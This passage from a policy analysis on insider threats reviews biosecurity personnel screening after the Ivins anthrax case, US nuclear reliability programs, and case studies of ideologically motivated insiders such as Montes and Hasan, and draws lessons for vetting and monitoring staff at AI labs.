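The panel had the better case for following up specific leads, since calling a psychiatrist whom an applicant has named takes little effort and affects few people. NSABB itself gave similar advice on work history, recommending that institutions contact former employers personally instead of relying on letters of reference. NSABB's strongest doubts were about psychological testing for everyone, and the panel's study of a single man could not resolve them.

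### The rules for Tier 1 agents

Both 2009 reports had supported dividing the select agent list by risk, so that the heaviest security would cover fewer laboratories. President Obama ordered this in 2010 and directed agencies to balance the effectiveness of security measures against the harm they might do to legitimate research. His executive order required a top category, Tier 1, for the agents most open to deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties or other devastating effects. To help choose them, more than 60 government experts scored all 82 agents and toxins on the list against 20 criteria, according to FESAP, the federal panel that advised on the order. Tier 1 now includes anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola.

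CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) introduced the new personnel rules that October. A laboratory with Tier 1 agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterward. Under the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the laboratory's security plan must include procedures for staff to report incidents or conditions in themselves and their colleagues that could affect access. These duties are in addition to the Security Risk Assessment.

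The rule requires much of what NSABB had opposed, but only for the most dangerous agents, and it leaves the details to each institution, as NSABB preferred. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* tells institutions to write their own policies for collecting and evaluating information about staff. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. The rule does not override privacy or employment law. Inspectors read the plan and any records, and interview staff. At a minimum, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, they look for a formal description of the program and for workers who are enrolled and adequately trained. A laboratory can meet that minimum without showing that its program would identify a dangerous person.

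As of mid-2026, the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual figures were for 2024. At the end of that year, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, and 119 of the 230 registered institutions were registered for Tier 1. An assessment is now valid for three years, down from five in 2009.

In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, roughly 0.4 percent of the decisions and close to the early rate. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one was restricted on the mental health ground. Four appealed and none succeeded. The FBI identified between 10 and 30 restricted persons each year from 2015 to 2023.

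No terrorist ties appear among the reasons for refusal, but the count covers only the grounds in the 2001 law and would leave out anyone refused under the suspicion grounds of 2002. Laboratories also reported no thefts in 2024, but this is only mildly reassuring because an inventory can miss the theft of a tiny sample.

### Ivins under each set of rules

Ivins offers a way to compare these rules, on the assumption that he sent the letters.

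| Rules | What they checked | Would they have stopped him? | Did the result depend on his own disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army clearance, 1980 | Disclosure forms and a background investigation | Possibly, if an investigator had called his psychiatrist | Partly: he named her on disclosure forms but left his psychiatric history off annual medical forms |
| Select agent rules, September 2001 | Shipping and receiving | No | No |
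| Restricted person list, late October 2001 | Eight grounds, mostly legal status and criminal record | No, and the letters were already in the mail | Hardly: full honesty about his treatment would not have put him on the list |
| Security Risk Assessment, 2003 | The same list, plus suspected terrorist or foreign ties | No | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Tier 1 rules, after 2012 | The employer's own assessment, reports by staff and continued monitoring | Possibly, if a colleague had reported him | Partly: he would have had to report himself, but colleagues could report him too |

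The restricted person list did not exclude Ivins because there was no official record of the alarming things he had done. If police had caught him burgling a sorority house and a court had convicted him of a serious crime, the list would have barred him for life. His therapy was voluntary, so it did not count. Only his involuntary hospital stay in July 2008 might have counted, if it legally amounted to a commitment, and by then the Army had already shut him out of its laboratories. He evidently passed the Security Risk Assessment, since he kept working with anthrax until 2007.

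The 1980 clearance is the panel's best example, but it is less persuasive because the Army also cleared him in 2004, when there was much more to find. A fuller record did not guarantee that anyone would put the information together.

The Tier 1 rules would have given colleagues a formal way to report their concerns. In 2000, two women he had worked with knew about his paranoid thoughts, which might well have been reportable as a condition affecting his access. But he had confided in them as friends, and they would have had to decide that a man already in treatment was a danger to the laboratory. Only mental health professionals knew about the plan involving poison. Staff reporting does not cover them, so an employer would have learned of the plan only from his medical records or from a therapist who broke confidence.

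### A dangerous belief and a clean record

Suppose a scientist believes that a pandemic would be good for the planet but has no criminal convictions, psychiatric history or ties to any violent group. None of the eight grounds from 2001 applies to her. The grounds from 2002 come closer, but they require a suspected crime or a link to a violent organization or a foreign power, so her opinion alone would not disqualify her.

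NSABB found that the terrorism grounds covered people suspected of terrorism that crosses national borders but not people suspected of purely domestic terrorism, and it recommended adding them. The change would still not apply to her, because an agency would have to suspect her of a crime.

She would probably pass psychological tests as well. The National Research Council cites a review by Randy Borum, who found that mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Terrorists are usually attached to principles and to other people, while classic psychopaths are not. A test for mental disorder is therefore better suited to finding someone like Ivins than someone like her.

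The remaining safeguard is the Tier 1 rules. If she told a colleague that most people ought to die, the colleague could report it and the institution would have to decide what to do. But the rules do not say which beliefs should count, and she could evade them by keeping quiet. An AI lab that copied the Security Risk Assessment would also fail to screen for beliefs, so it might exclude an engineer with an old drug conviction and admit a successionist who had never broken a law.

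### The case for peer reporting and engaged leadership

The main argument for peer reporting is that colleagues see a person every day and can notice problems that no official has recorded in a database. Both 2009 reports relied heavily on this argument. NSABB heard repeatedly that the best protection was a laboratory head who knew the staff well, encouraged teamwork and noticed when someone changed. Such a leader might also spot an unauthorized side project. The board wanted staff to be able to step back from dangerous work during an illness or a crisis without stigma, and it wanted safeguards against malicious reports.

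The National Research Council also argued, from research on attacks and espionage, that truly spontaneous acts are rare and that most attackers move from an idea to an act over time, giving signals on the way. People can learn to recognize these signals but are likely to miss them without training. However, much of this research consists of retrospective case studies of people who did harm, like the study of Ivins. Such studies cannot show how often harmless colleagues give the same signals.

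The committee's most detailed model came from airlines. The US pilots' union has a group of trained volunteers whom pilots can approach when stress or a conflict makes a colleague unfit to fly. The group keeps no written records, is independent of management and can refer a pilot to a mental health expert. Pilots have reason to use it because a report usually leads to help. The committee noted that safety-sensitive industries normally return people to their jobs after treatment.

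It is unclear whether such a system can also work for security. A pilot who reports a friend for exhaustion expects him back at work, but a biologist's report that a friend has talked about mass death may start an FBI investigation. The National Research Council left several of the hardest questions open, including what should happen to people who report themselves and whether managers would hold back for fear of a lawsuit. At NSABB's meeting, some participants worried that having to tell the government about every restriction on a person's access would destroy the trust that reporting depends on.

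Official hotlines offer little evidence that people report concerns readily. Two federal inspectors general run confidential systems for concerns about select agents, and since 2015 they have together received no more than five reports a year, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Staff may be raising concerns inside their institutions instead, which both 2009 reports would have preferred, but the hotline figures do not include those concerns. Even a complete count would not show whether the concerns were accurate. Eight people, for example, wrongly named Steven Hatfill to the FBI.

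The evidence for engaged leadership is even weaker. NSABB reported that people had often cited it as the most effective measure, but this was their opinion and not a measured result. The board had turned down a national reliability program because nobody could show that its tests worked, yet it recommended a better laboratory culture on weaker evidence. It can defend the difference because good management makes a laboratory safer and more pleasant even if no insider ever threatens it, and a mistaken conversation with a supervisor does less damage than a mistaken exclusion. Those are good reasons to try engaged leadership first, but they don't show that it would stop a determined insider.

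## Nuclear reliability programs: continuous checks and what their records show

US nuclear agencies had already been running reliability programs for decades when biologists were debating whether to adopt them. One program covers the armed forces, another covers the plants and laboratories that build nuclear weapons, and a third covers civilian power stations. All three require someone who knows the worker to keep deciding whether that worker is still fit for the job.

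### Three schemes and how they changed after 2001

The Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who handle, repair, guard or could launch nuclear weapons, and those who look after the codes. The department's manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), sorts jobs by access and knowledge. People who could help launch a weapon, or who know enough to tamper with one unnoticed, hold critical positions. Armed guards hold controlled positions, as do people who have access without that knowledge, such as crane operators. Cooks and clerks without access need no certification.

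Biodefense rules became stricter after 2001, but the Defense Department has spent much of the time since trying to simplify its nuclear reliability program. In 2012 the program covered more than 12,000 people in the Air Force alone and took nearly 38,000 hours of work on bases, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*. That is about three hours per person, though the figure seems to leave out duty time lost to suspensions. In 2013 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the program "mired in bureaucratic excesses", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force then rewrote its manual to remove requirements that individual bases had added. The Defense Department's 2015 manual forbids such additions in every service and lets the services write separate standards for guards. Another Air Force revision,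 which Inside Defense dates to April 2024, also aimed to simplify decisions.

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers staff and contractors who work with nuclear explosives or with the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The department proposed it in 2002 to replace the Personnel Assurance Program and the Personnel Security Assurance Program, which ran until 2004. The final rule moved people from both programs into the new one. The current version of the rule, 10 CFR 712, dates from 2018 and calls for continuous evaluation to find people whose judgment may be impaired by illness, alcohol, drugs or "any other condition or circumstance" that raises a security or safety concern.

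Private companies run most nuclear power plants, under rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One rule, 10 CFR 73.56, governs who may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. The company must check the person's identity, job history, credit and criminal record, and arrange a psychological assessment. Part 26 of the same code covers fitness for duty and requires random drug and alcohol tests. The NRC tightened access by order after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 it added limits on working hours to Part 26 to reduce mistakes by tired operators, and in 2009 it wrote stricter requirements into the access rule.

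### One technician's path through the program

Before an Air Force sergeant can start maintaining nuclear missiles, an officer called the certifying official has to decide whether she is reliable. He needs a background investigation from the last five years, and medical staff screen her health records for him. He also reads her personnel file and interviews her. The military tests her for drugs. The manual's criteria include emotional stability, sound judgment, technical skill, "allegiance to the United States" and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

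If her investigation is running late, the official can grant interim certification. She may then start work, but not in a two-person team with someone else who has interim certification.

Once she has the job, the certifying official must observe her often enough to keep judging her, and he considers her conduct off duty too. She has to report anything about herself or her colleagues that might affect reliability, including a pending divorce. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. The Defense Department relies on this continuing observation instead of a yearly recertification, whereas the Energy Department recertifies its people every year. Its process starts with a supervisor's review and a medical assessment. A manager then makes a recommendation, and a security specialist reviews the person's file, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*

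If the sergeant drinks heavily after her divorce and the police stop her for drunk driving, the certifying official must at least suspend her. A suspension takes her off nuclear duties for up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year. It is a precaution and does not decide whether she is unreliable. The Department of Energy describes immediate removal from its own program the same way.

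If the official concludes that she no longer meets the standard, he has 15 working days to give her his reasons in writing. A more senior reviewing official must then examine the case, even if she doesn't request it, and can hear her explanation. She stays off nuclear duties in the meantime, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025). If the reviewing official agrees, the removal goes on her permanent record. This review is her main protection against a mistake, since the manual doesn't provide for an outside hearing. The Energy Department offers a hearing before an administrative judge, while a power company need only provide an impartial review by its own management.

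The sergeant could come back only if she finished treatment, strictly followed an aftercare program for a year and got a favorable medical prognosis, and if the head of her service approved. Removal on some other grounds is harder to reverse. The manual excludes anyone who has ever used a drug that can cause flashbacks. It also requires removal when the certifying official loses confidence in someone's reliability, which gives a single superior a lot of power.

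### Mostly drink, drugs and discipline

The most detailed public figures on removals come from *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), which compiled the Defense Department's annual counts from 1975 to 1990. In 1975 the program covered 119,625 people and removed 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. The rate reached 5 percent in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9 percent by 1990, when the program removed 1,900 of 66,510 people. Everyone removed had already passed the initial screening. By comparison, the FBI's check had rejected 0.6 percent of applicants for access to select agents by 2009.

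| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits that made the person unreliable | 13,413 |
| Court-martial, serious civil conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (Abrams dates this count 1978–1989) | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Drugs and alcohol account for about 40 percent of removals. Forrow and Blair (1998) attribute another 20 percent to psychiatric problems, but Abrams's category also includes physical and character traits, so the psychiatric share may be smaller.

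The 1990 figure counts the people whom commanders found and removed over a year. It does not show, as Abrams concluded, that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, because the number who went unnoticed could be larger or smaller.

No equally detailed count since 1990 seems to be public. The services must still send the Pentagon a report each February, on a form that lists nine reasons for removal: personal conduct, mental disorders, money problems, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and other medical conditions. The form has no heading for loyalty or belief, even though allegiance is one of the qualifying criteria. Doubts about loyalty would more naturally come up in the security clearance process. Losing a clearance means removal from the program, but the form does not list that as a reason either.

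The old category of poor attitude might include some cases of belief, such as a missile officer who came to think nuclear weapons were immoral. It could also include officers who were bored or wanted to live somewhere warmer, and the figures combine them all.

Other nuclear powers screened for politics more openly, though partly through ethnicity and birthplace, which are crude proxies for belief. According to Abrams, the Soviet Union reserved demanding posts for recruits with "sound" political backgrounds and gave most of the sensitive nuclear positions to ethnic Russians. China preferred recruits from the countryside, where it expected more orthodox views.

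The American program therefore screens mainly for unreliability, which is far more common than malice. A guard who is drunk when intruders arrive is a danger even if he is loyal. But removing him is little evidence that the program would notice a sober, punctual colleague who had decided to help the intruders.

### Does watching people work?

In behavioral observation, supervisors and co-workers watch for changes in how a person acts and report anything worrying. All three schemes rely on it, and some evidence suggests that monitoring changes behavior. In a 1980 survey, 27 percent of US military personnel said they had used drugs in the past month. The military then adopted widespread urine tests and a "zero tolerance" policy, and by 1988 only 9 percent reported using drugs in the past year. Abrams thought this was the main reason that removals from the nuclear program fell.

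However, the evidence is much better for urine tests than for observation by colleagues, and people adapt to tests. Dumas (2001) suggested in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* that the campaign might have pushed some users toward LSD, which the military could not detect cheaply in mass urine tests.

Observation by colleagues failed at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 certified people were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine killed himself while on guard duty. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but nobody had reported it. A year later, according to the official account, a submarine technician named Shyam Drizpaul killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. His family's lawyer disputed this and said he was a victim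 too. Navy investigators found that people knew Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but that none of this had reached his superiors.

Supervisors who know about a problem may still have reasons not to act on it. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, describes an Army missile unit in which 23 suspected drug users stayed in the program because officials lacked hard evidence against them. At another site, a company commander ignored a request for drug testing for three months because he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he lost.

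At power plants, too, outsiders sometimes detect violations before the plant does. Fairewinds' *Fitness for Duty Event Reports*, which covers 2008 to 2013, found that police and other agencies had caught a significant fraction of violations away from the plants. Fairewinds campaigns against nuclear power and takes this as a sign that the programs are deficient. It could also mean that workers behave better at the plant, where they expect to be tested.

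### The two-person rule

The two-person rule for sensitive tasks works only if each person can recognize when the other does something wrong. According to Abrams, launching land-based missiles required four officers in two separate underground control centers to each decide to act, and any other center in the squadron could send a command to stop the launch.

The two people must also be independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 would be willing to misuse a weapon. If the pairs are random, both members will be willing in one pair in a million. But if a willing person can persuade one partner in ten, or already shares a cause with one in ten, the chance is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Greed and grievance can also spread between colleagues, but people with a cause actively try to recruit others to it.

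The second person also has to pay attention. Chatham House mentions several cases of misconduct reported in 2013, including one in which an officer broke the rules by sleeping with a door open.

Dumas (2010), in *The Human Factor*, argues that groups do not solve the problem of unreliable individuals, because subordinates leave bad news out of their reports and members of close groups suppress their doubts to keep the peace. He imagines a disturbed but charismatic submarine captain who draws an isolated crew into his delusions, as Jim Jones did with his followers at Jonestown. This scenario is speculative, and Dumas gives no example of it happening in a nuclear crew. His claim that groups withhold bad news is better supported.

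### The cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that some of the roughly 190 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. It first implicated 34 officers, and the number under suspicion soon rose to 92. Investigators eventually found that 79 had cheated or had known about the cheating and not reported it, according to *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* (Jacobson, 2014).

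All of them held critical positions, had passed the checks, and worked under continuous evaluation in a program that relied on them to report one another. Yet the cheating was discovered by accident, when agents looking into alleged drug use found test material on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The Air Force's final report said the cheating might have gone undetected without the drug case (Newstalk KGVO, *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*).

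The officers had a motive that no background check would reveal. Investigators quoted in the Observer-Reporter said commanders demanded near-perfect scores "while tacitly condoning" rule-bending. When almost the whole missile force retook the test that January, 95.6 percent passed, so most officers could evidently pass without help. The Air Force dismissed nine commanders at the base, and the colonel in charge resigned, though investigators concluded that none of the commanders had taken part in or known about the specific cheating.

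Outside reviewers had also missed the problem. The 2013 task force that complained about the reliability program's paperwork had called the nuclear Air Force "thoroughly professional, disciplined" (Burns, 2014, *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*).

Many people who would help a friend cheat on an exam would report him for stealing a warhead, so the cheating doesn't show that these officers would have covered up an attack. But peer reporting depends on colleagues who see enforcing the rules as their job, and at Malmstrom a large share of them were breaking the rules together. Adding more observers from the same group would not have helped much, and the drug investigators succeeded partly because they came from outside it.

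### No attacks, and several possible reasons

*A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) reports that no nuclear weapon has ever been launched without authorization or detonated by accident. Insiders have sabotaged nuclear power plants, but the weapons record is impressive. Reliability programs may have helped, by removing dangerous people or by discouraging them from applying. It is also possible that hardly anyone in these jobs has ever wanted to misuse a weapon, or that locks, codes and the two-person rule stopped the few who did.

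Britain offers a rough comparison. As of 1991, Abrams wrote, it gave its nuclear personnel no screening beyond the normal military checks, and its weapons lacked the electronic locks that the United States used on many of its weapons. Britain also had no unauthorized launch. This is limited evidence, because Britain is only one country and its much smaller force had fewer chances for something to go wrong. But a record of no unauthorized launches can't be strong evidence for a reliability program if a country without one has the same record.

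Researchers could learn more from cases that fell short of an attack if the Defense Department published how often a colleague's report led it to discover someone preparing a theft or sabotage. The department could also compare the later careers of people it removed with those of similar people it kept. The published removal figures include neither kind of information.

### What changes at an AI lab

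The Defense Department has powers that a private employer lacks. It can court-martial service members and examine their medical records without permission, although civilians and contractors must sign an authorization before it can see theirs. It can also move a suspended technician to other work on the same base. An AI company can reassign staff too, but US disability law limits the medical questions it may ask.

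Even weapons workers, who are used to strict security, do not accept every intrusion. In 1992 a union of security guards at the Nevada Test Site sued the Energy Department over the order that created one of its earlier reliability programs. AI researchers, many of whom come from universities where they published openly, would probably object sooner.

The manual also limits certified positions to the smallest number the mission needs. A lab could do the same by listing the jobs that allow someone to copy model weights or alter a training run, and certifying only the people in those jobs. This would be harder than on a missile base, where many people have access without technical knowledge, because the people with the most access at a lab are often the ones who understand the system best. They may also be very hard to replace, which would give managers the same reason to overlook problems that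 the Army commander had for putting off drug testing.

Observing staff would also be harder at an AI lab. Missile crews follow checklists, so a departure from routine stands out, but researchers are paid to try new things, and an unfamiliar program running at midnight may be an ordinary experiment. A two-person rule for exporting model weights is easier to copy because it applies to a specific act. Malmstrom is a reason to choose the second person from a different team, preferably one whose members don't all share the same friends and convictions if the worry is ideology.

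Nuclear power plants are in some ways a closer model for AI labs than missile bases are, because private companies employ and vet the staff. But a plant operator must satisfy the NRC to keep its license, so it has less freedom over vetting than an AI company has.

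## Ideological insiders who had passed screening

Most removals from the nuclear programs were for alcohol, drugs or disciplinary problems, so the removal figures are of little use for understanding insiders who act from belief. Case histories are more useful, though there are few of them. This section compares four people who passed whatever checks their employers made.

Rodney Wilkinson planted four bombs in South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station in December 1982. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 32 at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. Ilyass Boughalab worked as a weld inspector at Belgium's Doel nuclear plant before he left to fight for the Islamic State in Syria. No public evidence links him to any damage at the plant.

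The quality of the evidence varies. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) draws on more than 250,000 pages on Montes and a prison interview with her. *A Ticking Time Bomb*, by Senators Lieberman and Collins (2011), examines what the Army and the FBI had known about Hasan. Wilkinson's story is largely self-reported, and the timing of Boughalab's conversion comes from his family.

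| Person | Checks passed | When the belief formed | Who noticed | Response | What exposed the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson | Hiring at Koeberg, twice | Probably before his second job there | Nobody, as far as is known | None | He and his partner told a newspaper in 1995 |
| Montes | FBI check in 1980, DIA investigation in 1986, two reinvestigations and a polygraph | In graduate school, after the FBI check but before DIA hired her | An official in the mid-1980s and a colleague in 1996 | Interviews, after which she kept her access | An FBI hunt for an unidentified Cuban agent |
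| Hasan | The Army's standards for officers | While he was serving | An instructor, a colleague and an FBI office | Favorable evaluations and a short FBI inquiry | The shooting |
| Boughalab | Security screening for the plant | After his clearance, according to his family | His family, at least in hindsight | None known | His departure for Syria |

### Beliefs that formed between checks

When the FBI investigated Montes in March 1980 for a job at the Justice Department, the people it spoke to described her as loyal and very moral. They may well have been right, since by her own account she took little interest in politics until she began a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in 1982. There she became outraged by US support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Most of her professors and fellow students agreed with her.

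One of those students was working for Cuban intelligence. In the summer of 1984 the student asked whether Montes would translate news articles for some friends, and Montes agreed to help when they had dinner in New York that December. She made a secret trip to Cuba in March 1985 and applied to DIA in June. Montes always denied that the Cubans had sent her to DIA, although her lawyer said during plea negotiations that they had. Either way, she was already a Cuban agent when she started work there in September.

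DIA gave Ana Montes access to its most sensitive material in February 1986, four months before it finished its own investigation. It relied partly on a favorable FBI report that was almost six years old and described her before she went to graduate school. A newer check would have been more likely to catch her, but the views it could have found were common on her campus. Her secret trip to Cuba was stronger evidence, but she had traveled by way of Madrid and Prague.

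Boughalab's family said he converted after his check, though relatives may prefer an account in which the change was sudden and they had little time to notice it. Hasan's radicalization also became visible after he joined the Army, so a check at entry would probably have missed it.

Wilkinson's case was probably the opposite. He worked at Koeberg twice and got access both times, which the Mail & Guardian called astonishing given his background. In interviews published by South African History Online, he described the bombing as "a political statement against apartheid, pollution and a dirty war". He also warned that he might now remember the story as people tell it rather than as it happened.

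A stricter political check might have kept Wilkinson out, but the plant would have had to treat opposition to apartheid as a security risk. Ideological insiders can act for a good cause, and the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero* reports that many South Africans still revere those who bombed such targets.

### Warnings that led nowhere

During his medical training, Hasan defended Osama bin Laden and suggested that Muslim Americans in the military might be prone to kill fellow soldiers, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *"Ticking Time Bomb" Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*. An instructor and a colleague each called him a "ticking time bomb", but his formal evaluations presented his preoccupation with violent extremism as useful research on counterterrorism.

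Those evaluations later misled the FBI. One of its counterterrorism task forces noticed that Hasan was writing to a suspected terrorist, whom CBS News identifies as Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who encouraged Muslims to kill US troops. It passed the first messages to a second task force, which read Hasan's evaluations and decided that he was doing legitimate research. The first task force thought the second's inquiry was "slim" but dropped the matter to avoid a bureaucratic confrontation. Neither told Hasan's commanders about the messages.

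Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, discuss this kind of failure in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They argue that staff may ignore even glaring signs if their incentives, or the way information moves through the organization, discourage reporting. Security managers tend to assume that staff will report such signs. Bunn and Sagan also warn managers against believing that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere.

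A person who reports a colleague may lose a friend or face a complaint, and if the report prevents an attack, nobody will know. A supervisor who writes a bland evaluation avoids an unpleasant meeting, and another supervisor may have to deal with what happens next. Everyone who saw part of Hasan's behavior could also assume that someone more senior had seen the rest.

Lieberman and Collins wanted the Pentagon to name violent Islamist extremism in its policies and train staff to distinguish it from ordinary Muslim belief. They objected that the Pentagon had treated the shooting as workplace violence or undefined extremism. Clearer training might have helped supervisors who were unsure how to interpret Hasan's behavior. But the senators also found that his conduct broke existing Army standards and that his superiors had the authority to discipline or discharge him. His superiors could therefore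 have acted without a new rule about extremist beliefs.

In Montes's case, people did report their suspicions. Around the time she left the Justice Department, an official suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed US policy in Nicaragua. An investigator asked her about this in June 1986, and she answered that citizens had a right to criticize their government. DIA decided, apparently on legal advice, not to pursue the matter. She later said the interview had taught her to be much more careful about what she said at work, which may have made her harder to catch.

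A colleague reported Montes again in 1996. That February, Cuba shot down aircraft flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. Montes had arranged a meeting the day before between US officials and members of a think tank who had just visited Cuba. After the shootdown, one of the think tank's representatives told the press that the United States shared the blame. The colleague had also heard that Montes left a crisis team at the Pentagon early after an upsetting phone call. He suspected that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the events with her help.

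He reported this in April, and a DIA investigator interviewed Montes in November. Other people who knew about the meeting supported her account, so the investigator could not substantiate the allegation. The colleague was right to suspect her, but part of his evidence was secondhand and the rest had innocent explanations. DIA concluded that another warning about Montes came from an employee who simply disliked her. Acting on every report of this quality would ruin the careers of many innocent people.

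The same problem would arise at an AI lab. Researchers' work there includes discussing whether AI might replace humanity, so a manager could describe a successionist's preoccupation with the idea as research, and would often be right. Hasan's case suggests that whoever investigates a concern should speak to the people who raised it rather than rely on the personnel file. The Montes case shows that even a proper interview may not resolve the concern.

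### How they came to light

Routine checks exposed none of the four. Wilkinson escaped from Koeberg on a bicycle. The African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement against apartheid, claimed responsibility for the attack (van Wyk, 2015, *Nuclear terrorism in Africa*). The public learned how the attack had worked after the apartheid government fell, when Wilkinson and his partner, Heather Gray, told their story to a journalist, who published it in *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)* (Beresford, 1995). *The man who blew up Koeberg* (Davis, 2020) puts the damage at $519 million.

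A Koeberg executive later claimed that managers had expected an attack and had predicted the date, December 16, 1982. The Mail & Guardian pointed out that he did not explain why they failed to stop it. Even if the claim is true, the managers may not have known which employee would carry out the attack.

The search for Montes began with evidence that Cuba had an agent in the US government. Investigators first thought the agent probably worked at the CIA. They looked for a suspect who had traveled to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the Air Force routinely destroyed its flight records after six months. Censors have blacked out most of the passage on how suspicion turned to Montes, though its heading, "Serendipity", is legible. A counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "we got lucky".

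The FBI made quick progress once it had identified Montes as a suspect. From May 2001 its agents watched her make calls from pay phones to pass coded messages. They found a shortwave radio in her closet and decoded exchanges with Cuban intelligence on her computer. They arrested her on September 21, sooner than they wanted, because they feared she would tell Cuba about plans for the war in Afghanistan. She pleaded guilty and received a 25-year sentence.

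Montes lasted so long partly because she never took a classified document out of the building. She memorized what she read and wrote it down later, so the guards who searched bags at the door had nothing to find. She also searched DIA's computers only for subjects that her job could explain, because she believed the agency could monitor her. An insider at an AI lab could steal a research idea by memorizing it. Model weights are far too large to memorize, so a thief has to copy files, and the lab has a chance to block or record the copying. Access limits and file-transfer monitoring would therefore protect weights better than they would protect ideas.

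Most other espionage cases were also discovered by means other than routine vetting. Herbig (2017) tallied the known methods of detection in cases that began in 1990 or later. Of the 107 entries, 38 were surveillance and 24 were tips. Suspicious polygraph results were rare enough that she put them in a miscellaneous group of 18, along with captured documents and arrests for other crimes. These figures are rough because some cases involved several methods and the authorities often conceal how they caught a spy. Surveillance usually starts only after something else has drawn attention to a person, so the tally does not show what first raised suspicion.

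### How often belief is the motive

Among Americans who spied for a single motive, divided loyalty to another country or cause, as in Montes's case, became more common after the 1980s. Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, compared 173 Americans by when they began spying. Among those with a single motive, money accounted for 47 percent of those who began before 1980, 74 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 7 percent of those who began later. Divided loyalties accounted for 57 percent of that last group.

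Only 14 of the 37 people who began spying in 1990 or later had a single motive, so 7 percent was one person and 57 percent was eight. The gap was smaller in Herbig's later study, which covered more cases from the same period.

| Study | Began spying | People with a single motive | Money | Divided loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig (2008) | 1947–1979 | 43 | 20 (47%) | 7 (16%) |
| Herbig (2008) | 1980–1989 | 35 | 26 (74%) | 4 (11%) |
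| Herbig (2008) | 1990–2007 | 14 | 1 (7%) | 8 (57%) |
| Herbig (2017) | 1990–2015 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 9 (41%) |

Counting everyone by their main motive, including people who had several, is more informative. The Washington Times (2008) did this with the earlier study and found that divided loyalties were the main motive for 17 of the 37 recent spies and money for 10. Among those who began before 1990, money was the main motive for 77 and divided loyalties for 22. In the 2017 update, which covers 67 recent offenders, money was ahead again, with 25 to 24 for divided loyalties.

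Some of that reversal comes from a change in definition. The update counts leaks, economic espionage and illegal exports as espionage, and people who illegally export restricted parts are more likely to be motivated by money. Both studies support the claim that belief and loyalty have become more common motives since the Cold War, but the update does not support the stronger 2008 claim that money was no longer the main motive.

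Even these figures are an imperfect guide to ideological insiders. The "divided loyalties" category includes attachment to a country where a person has relatives, which is different from devotion to an idea. In the 2008 study, only five of the 37 recent spies were committed to communism, the clearest example of an ideology in the data. More than a third of the 37 had no security clearance, so they had not passed the main check.

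The figures show a limit of financial checks. Debt or sudden wealth may point to someone who spies for money, but Montes lived frugally in a modest apartment and said she would have refused payment. However, a lack of payment doesn't prove that a spy acted out of belief. About half of the 94 unpaid spies in the 2017 study were caught before they could hand anything over.

### Why psychological tests miss believers

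Research on terrorism gives little reason to expect that a personality test would reveal beliefs that a financial check misses. The National Research Council quotes the political scientist Martha Crenshaw, who wrote in 1981 that "the outstanding common characteristic of terrorists is their normality". Randy Borum's review found mental illness no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population, and described researchers as nearly unanimous that mental illness is not usually a critical factor in terrorism.

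A clinical test identifies answers that are unusual compared with those of a reference group. A widely used example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire given to candidates for police and nuclear plant jobs. Such a test can detect ideologues only if their answers differ from the reference group's.

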